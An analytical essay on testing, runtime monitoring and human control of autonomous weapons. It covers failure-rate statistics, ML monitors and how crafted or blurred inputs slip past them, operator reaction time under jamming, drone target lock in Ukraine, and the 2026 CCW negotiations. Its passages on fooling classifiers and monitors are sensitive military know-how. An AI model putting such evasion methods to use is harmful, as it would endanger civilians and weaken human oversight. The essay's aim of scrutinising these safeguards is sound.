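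It is hard to say which software changes count as material modifications. A retrained model may have the same average accuracy as before but make mistakes on different vehicles. A reviewer could detect this by rerunning the old tests and comparing the individual errors. A rule about modifications might not require a review when a weapon is moved from desert to suburbs, because the weapon itself hasn't changed. The British rule that Buchan quotes, which covers any change in "use or capability", is safer because desert tests are weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in suburbs.

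### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run a weapon through *n* trials and it never fails. If it has the same chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

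| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 | about 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The imaginary vehicle-hunting weapon needed a wrong-match rate of about 1 in 2,000 to keep wrong matches to 10% of all matches among 1,000 civilian vehicles and 5 true targets. To show that it meets this standard, testers would have to present it with about 6,000 civilian vehicles and get no wrong matches.

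A good weapon can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted 1 in 1,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. The manufacturer will then be tempted to make a small change and try again. But a weapon that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing each time, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A reviewer therefore needs to know about every series of trials, including the ones the manufacturer abandoned.

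The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames of one lorry driving past on one afternoon may provide little more information than a single trial. If the weapon's mistakes depend mainly on the model of vehicle, the number of different models tested matters much more than the number of times each one drives past.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If it rained during 150 of the 3,000 trials, the bound for rain alone is 3/150, or 2%, which is twenty times the overall bound. If 15 trials took place in rain at night, the bound for those conditions is nearly 20%. There is no bound for snow, because nobody ran a trial in it. An enemy who learns which conditions the testers left out has a reason to fight in them.

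### Simulators, test ranges and mock enemies

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They started with 2,212 synthetic images and applied five kinds of degradation, such as fog and blur, at three strengths, producing more than 33,000 further test images. The software made errors on 20.2% of the original images and on 81.6% of those with the heaviest noise.

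A simulator leaves out whatever its makers did not know about or think to include. Its images may also differ from real ones in ways that people hardly notice but that affect a neural network. Dario and colleagues also had real landing footage, but left it out because software trained on synthetic images would have needed further adaptation to handle it.

Field trials use the real sensors in real dust and heat, so they can reveal what the simulator missed. But they are slow. At ten flights a day, with one trial per flight, 3,000 trials take 300 days. Test ranges are also simpler than battlefields. The testers know every vehicle on the range because they put it there, no refugees drive through, and no crew climbs out to surrender.

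In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the weapon fail with camouflage, decoys or false signals. Buchan mentions altering the look of a school bus so that software takes it for a military transport. A skilled team can find in a day a weakness that thousands of random trials would miss. If the team finds none, testers still can't estimate a failure rate, and the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because the team's attacks are not a random sample of what an enemy might try. An enemy who has captured a copy of the weapon may also have far longer to experiment than the team.

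Each method can cover some of the others' gaps. Engineers can search for weak spots in simulation, use field trials to check whether the simulator predicted them correctly, and use a mock enemy to look for weak spots that neither simulation nor field trials revealed. If the field results differ from the simulator's predictions, the thousands of simulated trials lose most of their value as evidence.

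### Recognising vehicles on new ground

Armed forces publish few test results for targeting software, but researchers have tested similar software on public data. Some of the clearest results concern synthetic aperture radar, which builds images of the ground from radar echoes and works in darkness and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a large set of radar images of vehicles and reported that changes in imaging conditions remained a major obstacle to recognizing them.

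*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (November 2026) measured how large that obstacle is. A network named the correct type of vehicle in 96.8% of pictures from the scenes it had trained on, but in only 22.8% of pictures from new scenes. Guessing would have scored 2.5%. Removing the background from the pictures raised the score on new scenes to 30.8%, close to the best published result of 33.6% for this kind of image. Most of the drop remained, so the background explains only part of it.

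The researchers also erased the vehicles from MSTAR, an older and widely used set of radar pictures of military vehicles, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge of each picture. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, about seven times better than chance. This can happen if the people who collected the pictures imaged each type of vehicle on its own patch of ground. A reviewer who saw only the high score on familiar scenes would not have known that the network could do so well with the vehicles removed, which is the kind of luck Buchan warns about.

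These scores don't measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong target. The network had to tell many types of vehicle apart, and confusing one civilian car with another would do no harm. A weapon that only has to separate tanks from everything else has an easier task, and armed forces may have better training data. Even so, a weapon that had learned to recognise the ground where tanks usually park could mistake a civilian lorry parked there for a tank.

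Results from infrared cameras are similar. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) scored a detector by how well the area it marked overlapped with the true target, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.608 on one set of images and 0.001 on another, which showed tiny ships seen from space. No sensible buyer would expect it to cope with such an extreme change, but its scores on two less extreme sets, 0.543 and 0.291, also differed widely.

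People are not good at guessing which changes will matter. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested a widely used detector on images of people. It found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs and 66.1% in images with rain, snow or fog. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including bad weather, paintings and cartoons, it found an average of 29.1%. A tester who tried only bad weather might have concluded that the detector copes well with change.

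### Checks that run during the mission

A weapon can also carry software that checks whether it is still operating in conditions like those of its tests. Dario and colleagues distinguish three types of monitor:

- **Operating limits:** the monitor compares measurements with fixed rules. Their landing system had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and to roll no more than 10 degrees. A munition's limits could cover its search area, altitude and remaining time.
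- **Unfamiliar inputs:** the monitor compares each image with the training data before the main software processes it. Theirs measured brightness, colour saturation, the variety of the pixels and the number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values.
- **The model's own behaviour:** the monitor examines values inside the neural network, or its confidence scores, for patterns that differ from those behind correct answers.

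Fixed limits are the easiest to verify because an engineer can read the rules, but engineers also have to make sure that the training data match them. Dario and colleagues found that 36% of the training images in their public dataset lay outside the landing system's limits, and they removed those images.

Their results show how much the monitors caught and what they cost, as shares of all 2,212 test images:

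| Monitors in use | Errors that got through | Correct results wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating limits | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model's own behaviour | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, good and bad. About 18% of the accepted images still contained errors, compared with 20% when there was no monitor, so relying on the accepted images would reduce errors only slightly. The detector was small, the monitors were simple and the standard for a correct answer was strict, so better equipment should perform better. Dario and colleagues say that rejecting so many good images makes the monitors unfit for safety-critical use as they stand.

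Zimmermann and colleagues got better results by training a monitor to predict when the detector would miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, more general vision model. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the ordinary images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3%. Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs raised this figure only to about 65%, because unfamiliar inputs did not cause the detector's mistakes on those images.

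On the six unfamiliar kinds of image, the trained monitor raised the average share of people detected only from 29.1% to 34.2%, so the detector still missed about two-thirds of the people in the images that the monitor let through. In rain, snow and fog, which are more relevant to a battlefield than cartoons, the detector found 71.4% of people, up from 66.1%.

Monitors that check the weapon for faults also have to trade missed detections against false alarms. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) describes a monitor for damaged drone propellers. In one test it detected 80% of the damage with a false alarm rate of 20.4%, and detecting 95% raised that rate to 69.4%. In another set-up it detected 81% to 93% with a false alarm rate of 5%, so a buyer should ask how the manufacturer obtained the advertised figure.

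False alarms are more of a problem when faults are rare. If one flight in 100 has a damaged propeller, and the 80% detection rate and 20.4% false alarm rate apply to whole flights, then 1,000 flights will produce 8 true alarms and about 202 false ones. The paper describes the 20.4% rate as acceptable because a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. That may be true for a drone that can land for an inspection, but a crew that has had 200 false alarms is unlikely to take the next one seriously.

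### Falling back to a safe state

An alarm helps only if the weapon or its operator then does something safe. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a system could carry out a risk-minimising manoeuvre or consult a human operator. According to the ICRC, civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for human intervention or a fail-safe.

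A munition in the air cannot simply stop as a factory robot can, so its designers have to choose another safe state. It can keep circling with its ability to attack switched off, which gives the operator time but uses up fuel. It can fly to an empty area and come down there, if its navigation still works. It can destroy itself, but over a town the debris may hurt people. A sensible design would try these in order, checking which are still possible given the fault. For example, if a false satellite signal caused the alarm, a munition that uses the same signal to find the empty area may come down somewhere else.

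If the classifier in a ship's missile defence encounters something unfamiliar while a missile is approaching, holding fire may be more dangerous than switching to a simpler rule, based on speed and direction, that the crew understand and have tested separately.

Testers have to test the fallback too, by deliberately introducing faults. It will rarely operate in normal use, so a defect could go unnoticed for years. They should also check how the weapon returns to normal operation. If it resumes attacking by itself as soon as one clear image arrives, an intermittent fault could make it attack at the wrong moment.

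### Why the operator still has to look

A monitor can fail on the same inputs as the software it checks. In the runway tests with the heaviest noise, the detector made errors on 81.6% of all images. The monitor that read the detector's internal values missed the errors on 76.9% of all images, because the noise had disrupted those values. The simpler monitor, which checked for unfamiliar inputs, caught every error only because it rejected every image.

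That monitor also had blind spots. When Dario and colleagues applied a medium blur resembling frosted glass, the detector made errors on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors together missed more than 70% of those errors. Presumably the blur did not change the brightness, colour and edges enough to look unusual. An enemy could search for such blind spots. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an image crafted to fool both the detector and the second vision model could get past their monitor.

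Even a perfect monitor would establish only that the software is working as it did in its tests. If the weapon has correctly identified a troop carrier, the monitor would not raise an alarm about a bus about to pass the carrier, so the operator still needs her own view of the surroundings.

If the operator examined only the matches that a monitor flags, she would have fewer to check but could miss some errors. Eight weapons that each find four matches an hour produce 32 an hour. If the rates from the runway tests carried over, the three monitors would flag 13 of them, and about three of the 19 she didn't examine would be wrong. She might also take the absence of an alarm as confirmation that a match is correct, and training about automation bias has done little to prevent that kind of mistake.

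A monitor is therefore most useful as an additional trigger for a check. It can run continuously, whereas an operator can get bored, and it can detect some faults, such as a slightly degraded sensor, that an operator would never notice on a screen.

### Can enough testing license wider use?

Supporters of wider use argue that societies come to trust most dangerous machines through testing, including machines that few people fully understand. On this view, once a weapon has passed enough trials in enough settings, an army may use it in those settings and add others as the evidence grows. The Pentagon takes a similar position on software agents. When it announced a network of them for battle management in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

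*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current methods can support such promises. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system behaves repeatably and that old evidence stays valid. All eight hold less well for AI agents, because agents choose their own sources and tools, keep memories and act in long chains of steps. An agent with a memory may behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues conclude that test results for agents do not justify predictions about how they will behave in service.

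They think testing with mature methods could still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a bounded mission or obeys limits that other software enforces while the agent runs. They also want the evidence to have an expiry date and a named owner. Their study covers command systems and excludes ordinary image classifiers, so it doesn't show that a munition whose software no longer changes is untestable. It is more relevant to weapons that would keep learning or coordinate with one another in flight.

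The ICRC would ban weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, however many trials they pass. Successful trials cannot resolve that objection for a weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules. The dispute over a fixed classifier is about facts, so evidence could settle much of it.

The most useful evidence would come from predictions that can be checked. Before testers take a weapon to a new region, they could publish an upper bound on its wrong-match rate there, and an independent team could then choose the places and count the errors. If the bound was 1 in 1,000 and the team found ten wrong matches among 1,000 civilian vehicles, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If the bounds are set at 95% confidence, at most about one in twenty should fail in the long run. If only about two failed across forty new regions, there would be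 a strong case that test results carry over to new regions. If fifteen failed, each new region would need its own trials.

It would also help to know whether accuracy on new terrain keeps rising as developers train on more scenes, or levels off too low. After weapons enter service, armies could record what share of failures their testers had anticipated. The comparable figure for the self-driving cars that crashed in California in 2023 was 17%, and a much higher share for weapons would support wider use.

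The public results so far support the sceptics on vehicle recognition. A fall from 96.8% to 22.8% between familiar and new scenes is far too large for a reviewer to approve use in one landscape based on tests in another. Testing supports the use of a ship's missile defence much better, since it meets only a few kinds of fast object over open water. Armed forces may have classified results that would change this assessment for vehicles, but nobody else could rely on those results until at least an independent reviewer had seen them.

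## What happens when the operator cannot see or act in time?

For every check during a mission, a picture must reach the operator and a command must reach the weapon. In war, the enemy jams radio links, some attacks unfold in seconds, and one person may supervise several weapons. This is the strongest practical objection to live monitoring and frequent checks. Those who raise it can agree that such checks protect civilians, but argue that the checks will often be impossible against a capable enemy, so a force that relies on them will have to either call off the attack or proceed without the check.

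### The time budget

Whether an operator can stop a strike is a matter of subtraction:

time left = time from alert to point of no return − link delay − time to understand − time for the command to take effect

Suppose a munition sends its operator an alert and an image 12 seconds before it can no longer break off its dive. They take 2 seconds to reach her console. She needs 8 seconds to find the object on the screen, recognise it as a bus and decide to stop. Her command takes 1 second to reach the munition and turn it away. That leaves 12 − 2 − 8 − 1 = 1 second to spare.

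The numbers are invented, but they show how small changes use up the margin:

| Change to the example | Calculation | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 − 2 − 8 − 1 | 1 |
| The link delay doubles | 12 − 4 − 8 − 1 | −1 |
| She has to deal with another alert first | 12 − 2 − 8 − 8 − 1 | −7 |
| The alert comes 10 seconds earlier | 22 − 2 − 8 − 1 | 11 |

Even in the first row, the operator will sometimes run out of time, because 8 seconds is an average. If her time to understand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, she will finish within the 9 seconds available only about 69% of the time. An alert 4 seconds earlier would raise that to more than 99%, but a munition travelling at 50 metres a second would have to recognise the object from about 200 metres farther away. A munition attacking a parked lorry could also circle once before diving, which would give the operator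 far more time than a faster link would.

The problem gets worse when one operator controls several weapons at once. According to Bode and Watts, the Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one operator can effectively control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. In such an attack, the alerts will tend to arrive together. The Institute for the Study of War cites an unnamed Russian defence industry source who similarly claimed that AI lets an operator control several small attack drones by switching between them. Switching may help the operator fly the drones, but the operator still has to examine their targets one at a time.

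### Close-in defence at sea and on land

Navies faced this problem early. According to CNAS (2021), the first American air-defence computers gave operators a picture of the sky, and the operators ordered the defences to engage. In 1956 the US Navy began developing a smaller version for its ships. The military later fielded weapons that automated every step of an engagement.

Because the earth curves, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres from about 28 kilometres at best. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. If the ship's longer-range defences miss it and a close-in gun opens fire at 2 kilometres, less than 7 seconds remain. A missile three times as fast arrives about 30 seconds after the radar detects it and about 2 seconds after the gun opens fire.

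Nobody can judge a shot in 2 seconds, so the crew decide beforehand when to switch the gun to automatic, in which directions it may fire, and which speeds and courses count as a threat. After that they can hold fire when a helicopter takes off, or stop the gun if it starts shooting at the wrong target. The ICRC says supervised close-in defences let the user cancel or suspend an attack when necessary, which is true over several minutes but hardly true of a single burst.

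This arrangement is widely accepted at sea. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why such defences are easier to control than newer autonomous weapons. Users know roughly where the weapon will apply force. They are beside it, so they can notice changes and adjust it or switch it off. The target profiles are also fixed and simple, since the targets are munitions in the sky. At sea there are usually few civilians nearby, and a crew that wrongly holds fire may lose the ship.

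Some of these advantages disappear when an army puts the same gun next to a city. Shells that miss fall back to the ground, and even those designed to explode in the air drop fragments. Airliners and police helicopters cross the same sky. The target profile may also have to be wider, because a rule that ignores anything slower than a missile would protect most civilian aircraft but also let through a propeller-driven attack drone. The operator is still beside the gun but away from the streets where debris lands. Commanders can restore some of the safety margin by closing the airspace and blocking certain directions of fire. The distinction between sea and land is only a rough guide to the danger. An airliner was shot down over the Persian Gulf in 1988, and a gun in an empty desert may endanger fewer people than one in a busy strait.

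### Loitering munitions in practice

Loitering munitions usually give an operator more time to act than a ship's gun does, and most of their designers have kept an operator involved. Bode and Watts compare the Harpy with the Harop, which the same manufacturer began developing in the late 1990s and equipped with a camera and a two-way data link. The Harop's operator can choose the search area, redirect the munition in flight, inspect the target, and call off the attack.

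Although human control formally increased after the Harpy, Bode and Watts argue that its quality may have declined. The Harpy attacks radars, but 14 of the 24 munitions in their catalogue can carry a warhead designed for use against people, and manufacturers promote several of them for fighting in cities. At least eight appear to have some form of target recognition software. Soldiers often launch the smaller models close to the front, where they have little time to question the software's output. Under those conditions, an operator can approve every strike without exercising much judgement.

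The study relies mainly on brochures, press reports and official statements, so it gives good reason to suspect that control has weakened but doesn't measure how much.

Bode and Watts's best-known case shows how thin the evidence can be. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. News media presented this as the first autonomous attack on soldiers, but the panel's report, more than 500 pages long, gives it one paragraph and does not establish that the Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode or that it killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, denied the claim. It had earlier advertised an autonomous mode, but afterwards it stressed that a human operator carries out the strike. Bode and Watts think STM changed its wording but probably not the technology.

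### Finishing an attack after the link fails

The war in Ukraine has since provided much better evidence, because jamming there constantly cuts links. The most common response is "target lock". UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* summarises a Business Insider interview in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses operations for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described how it works. A person finds a target and marks it in the camera image, and the software keeps it in view and steers towards it. If the video or command link fails, the drone continues to the marked target.

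An operator can lose contact with a weapon even without jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone that Ukraine uses, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can point its antenna away from the satellites. The operator may then lose the picture in the last seconds, when it matters most to notice someone walking up to the target.

There is good evidence that target lock is in regular use. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that the company The Fourth Law sells a module, the TFL-1, that gives various drones this ability. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly the drones by hand while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. Much of the testimony comes from Ukrainian soldiers and companies, who have reasons to praise the technology. It is convincing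 evidence of how the drones work, but provides little information about how often they lock onto the wrong object.

A drone that only follows a marked lorry or flies to a fixed target entered before launch is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person chose the target. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes a Ukrainian soldier using a laptop to program each drone with a target dozens of kilometres away.

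The distinction is harder to draw when the software loses the target and has to find it again. Suppose smoke hides a convoy for three seconds. When the smoke clears, the software must identify the lorry the operator marked. If it picks the next vehicle instead, it has in effect selected a new target, although the operator will probably believe the drone hit the lorry she chose. If that vehicle is an ambulance, the operator's original choice does little to protect it.

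### Drones that select a target

Some drones also search for a target themselves. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert describes how an operator guides a drone to an area, where it looks for a target even if contact is lost. The expert warns against sending a drone 200 kilometres by itself, because an error on the way could endanger civilians or friendly forces.

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station. For the last part of the flight, the drone selected its own target, using software that its developers had reportedly trained to recognise propane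 tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded.

The physical evidence is unusually strong. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone flew with about half a dozen others, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them. The drone's small onboard computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the types of object to attack.

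Radio silence and a missing antenna suggest that nobody was controlling the drone, but a drone flying to stored coordinates would look the same. Only the code indicates that the software could select a target. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports on another drone of the same type that hit a Ukrainian installation. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister inferred that it might be autonomous because it had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. This inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than readable code. In the Zaporizhzhia case, most of the evidence also came from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Nvidia, which makes the computer, confirmed only what the hardware was.

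In Zaporizhzhia, people had chosen the petrol station as the target, and the drone killed bystanders because it hit a wall. The deaths therefore do not show that the software misidentified anything. An operator with a working link might have steered around the building or called off the attack, so the case is better evidence of what can happen when nobody can intervene than of how well such software recognises targets.

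The claims about Ukraine's own weapons rest on weaker evidence. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Fedorov should know about such tests and had little obvious reason to invent them, but neither report comes with wreckage or data that outsiders could examine. By contrast, Zhluktenko says that all the systems now on the battlefield keep people substantially involved. Both accounts could be right if autonomous target selection is still mostly experimental. The defence minister's adviser says it is in early combat testing on both sides.

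Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, falls between following a target and selecting one. Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the air bases and the route, but it is unclear from Ukraine's brief description whether they had also chosen each aircraft.

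Public evidence about who or what selected the targets is poorer for other recent wars, including the 2026 Iran war.

### What can replace a live view?

If the operator may lose contact, the commander can limit in advance what the weapon can do without the operator. The most useful limit is on time. Suppose, as in the earlier model of a road, that something relevant changes once an hour on average. The chance that something has changed since the operator last saw the area depends on how long the weapon has been out of contact. The three longer times in this table are the maximum flight times that Bode and Watts give for three munitions. Operators of these munitions normally stay in contact, so the figures are for a case where the link fails at launch and the munition strikes at the end of its flight.

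| Time without contact | Chance that something relevant has changed |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds (the end of a dive after target lock) | 0.3% |
| 15 minutes (Switchblade 300) | 22% |
| 40 minutes (Lancet-3) | 49% |
| 6 hours (Phoenix Ghost) | more than 99% |

Losing contact for the last ten seconds is therefore very different from losing it for a whole search. The low figure for target lock applies only if the operator had a clear view and marked the right object, because a mistake made at the start remains however short the flight is.

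A small search area helps only if the weapon stays inside it. Jamming that cuts the control link often disrupts satellite navigation too, so the operator may lose her view just when the boundary becomes unreliable. Zhluktenko says that some drones avoid the navigation problem by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. The drone in Zaporizhzhia carried terrain images for the same purpose and still hit a building, so knowing its position was evidently not enough to prevent a collision.

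Restricting a weapon to narrow target types helps civilians only if those types are military. "Propane tank" is a fairly narrow type, but petrol stations have propane tanks. Defenders can also change the look of an object, as people in Zaporizhzhia have done by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. That may save the tanks, but nobody outside the team that developed the drone can know what it will attack instead.

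A self-destruct timer puts a definite end to the danger, and the idea is old. The ICRC points to a 1907 treaty that requires certain sea mines to become harmless when their users lose control of them, within an hour at most if the mines are unanchored. It also cites the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which exempts certain weapons only if their submunitions meet several conditions, including electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. But a timer cannot prevent a wrong strike before it runs out, and the history of landmines is a warning against relying on such limits. In 1996 governments adopted rules on fencing, monitoring and limiting the life of mines. A year later, most of them decided that these measures were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those mines altogether.

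None of these measures alerts anyone when a bus arrives. They substitute well for a live view when few buses could arrive in the time available, but poorly when the weapon searches a busy road for an hour. Bode and Watts therefore call for controls on duration and area that include self-deactivation or self-destruction if the operator's connection breaks.

### Should a weapon attack after losing contact?

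The military case against aborting is that if every drone aborted when it lost its signal, a jammer would protect everything around it. Zhluktenko says Ukrainian operators often lose the signal before impact. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* quotes a pilot who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without additional guidance. For an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy, failed attacks also mean more launches and more danger for the crews.

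Supporters of continuing can also argue that an artillery shell cannot be recalled either, and that a person has already judged a marked target. Aborting also has risks. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* describes a Ukrainian control kit that can make a ground robot retrace its route if it loses contact completely. An attack drone that has used most of its battery cannot fly back, so it has to come down somewhere with its warhead, possibly on a village.

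The first humanitarian argument for aborting is that the operator cannot carry out the duty to cancel an attack without a link, even if civilians arrive, soldiers surrender, or she realises that she marked the wrong vehicle. A lost link is also a warning sign, because jamming that cuts the link may affect the weapon's navigation too. If weapons continue by default, the enemy can use jamming to make a supervised weapon unsupervised, at a time and place that the commander did not choose.

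The strength of each case depends on what the weapon still has to do. Suppose the link fails shortly before impact in 60 of 100 attacks. If the weapon has already locked onto its target, and an operator with a working link would have cancelled 2% of these attacks, aborting all 60 would prevent about one wrong strike and give up about 59 sound ones. If the weapon is still searching and 30% of its matches are wrong, as in the earlier example with 200 civilian vehicles, aborting all 60 would prevent 18 wrong strikes and give up 42 sound ones. Few commanders would accept the first trade, but the second is hard to refuse when the 18 vehicles may be carrying civilians.

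A single rule for lost contact would therefore be a mistake. Continuing an attack is defensible when a person has seen and marked the target within the last few seconds, the lock has not broken, and no civilians were close by. A weapon that still has to find its target, or has lost the marked one, should stop attacking until contact returns, and end its mission safely if contact does not return. The exception is a place where the commander has good reason to believe that nothing civilian can match the target profile, such as a closed stretch of sea. Missile defences should normally keep firing, because their crews have already made the necessary judgements.

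To support such a rule, the weapon's software must be designed to record when the operator last saw the target and to detect when the lock has broken, which is difficult if the lock has moved smoothly from one lorry to another. Testers could measure how often that happens by jamming the link and driving similar vehicles past each other. Until they publish the results, target lock deserves less trust in a crowded street than against a lone tank in a field.

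## What have states agreed to require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each armed force decides how often an operator must look at the search area and what a weapon does when its link fails. The closest thing to common rules is a set of "elements" that a UN expert group adopted in September 2026. The elements affirm that people must exercise judgement and control over these weapons, but do not require the weapons to be predictable. The draft still included a clause on predictability the day before adoption.

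The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), so delegates could agree on wording without agreeing that it would be legally binding.

### Which weapons the elements cover

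The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's working draft of 18 December, characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets its target parameters or uses it only to destroy objects.

Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the test in the final version is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. This account relies on an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. On that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to be covered even if its crew always kept it in manual mode.

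He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses for itself within a category of targets is covered by the characterisation. A munition programmed to attack any troop carrier on 20 kilometres of road is therefore covered, while one sent against a particular column that staff have already found apparently is not. That line seems reasonable, but it leaves a gap because the second munition's software still has to distinguish the column from any buses that may be driving beside it by the time the munition arrives.

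### What the December text required

The December text did not mention predictability, but several of its clauses addressed related concerns. The most important clause prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances, which amounts to requiring predictable effects. It would rule out a landmine-like weapon wherever the user could not foresee who would set it off, even if the trigger was perfectly understood.

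A related clause said that states should make sure the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They could do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical area, and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself, but the clause gave no figures for these limits. A commander who let a weapon search a busy road for four hours would have set a time limit, but the clause would provide no way to judge whether four hours was too long.

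Under the clause on stopping a weapon, states should ensure that people can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition with a self-destruct timer but no data link would satisfy the second option, so the clause did not require anyone to be able to call off an attack or to see a reason to do so.

Another clause came closer to requiring a checkpoint. Under it, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If a munition found no tanks in its assigned area, a person would have to agree before it could move on to the next valley. But the clause applied only to changes in the mission parameters, so it did not require anyone to check the area if only the traffic changed.

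Much of the argument in Geneva was about the verbs in these clauses. The December text used "it is prohibited" for a few uses and "must" for some duties, such as holding individuals accountable. It used only "should" for the measures of control, for testing in realistic simulations, for training, and for "understandable human-machine interfaces". Even if the text became law as it stood, a state could ignore all the "should" provisions without breaching it.

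### The clause that came and went

By the summer of 2026, the draft had a clause on predictability, which the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes as paragraph 39(c) of the July draft. The clause asked states to ensure that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions were adequately predictable and reliable, and also covered traceability and explainability.

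The new clause, 39(c), added to the December text because it concerned how a weapon functions, while the older ban concerned its effects. A Harpy would probably have met 39(c) because its seeker is simple, but using one near a town could still have violated the ban. An image classifier that works well in familiar settings but badly elsewhere would have had more trouble with 39(c). The two provisions restricted different weapons, which is a good reason to have both.

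The group debated the clause, then numbered 40(c), on 2 September. According to the United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), much of the discussion was about how much predictability to ask for. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Ukraine, which was using such technology in a war, supported the clause and called it common sense, saying any responsible user would want a weapon to be reliable and predictable.

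Britain thought "explainable" would be clearer than "traceable", which can sound as if it means tracing a strike back to the person who ordered it. Engineers use "traceable" to mean that the data and logic behind a system's output can be reconstructed.

The next morning the chair circulated a revised draft that restored "adequately" but removed "explainable". According to the United Nations' record of that session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that some of them did not regard these words as agreed legal terms but that many others attached great importance to them. He had also changed the opening of paragraph 39 to ask states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities "can be understood", on the grounds that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The change matters because a manual can make a weapon understandable even if no operator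 on duty has understood it.

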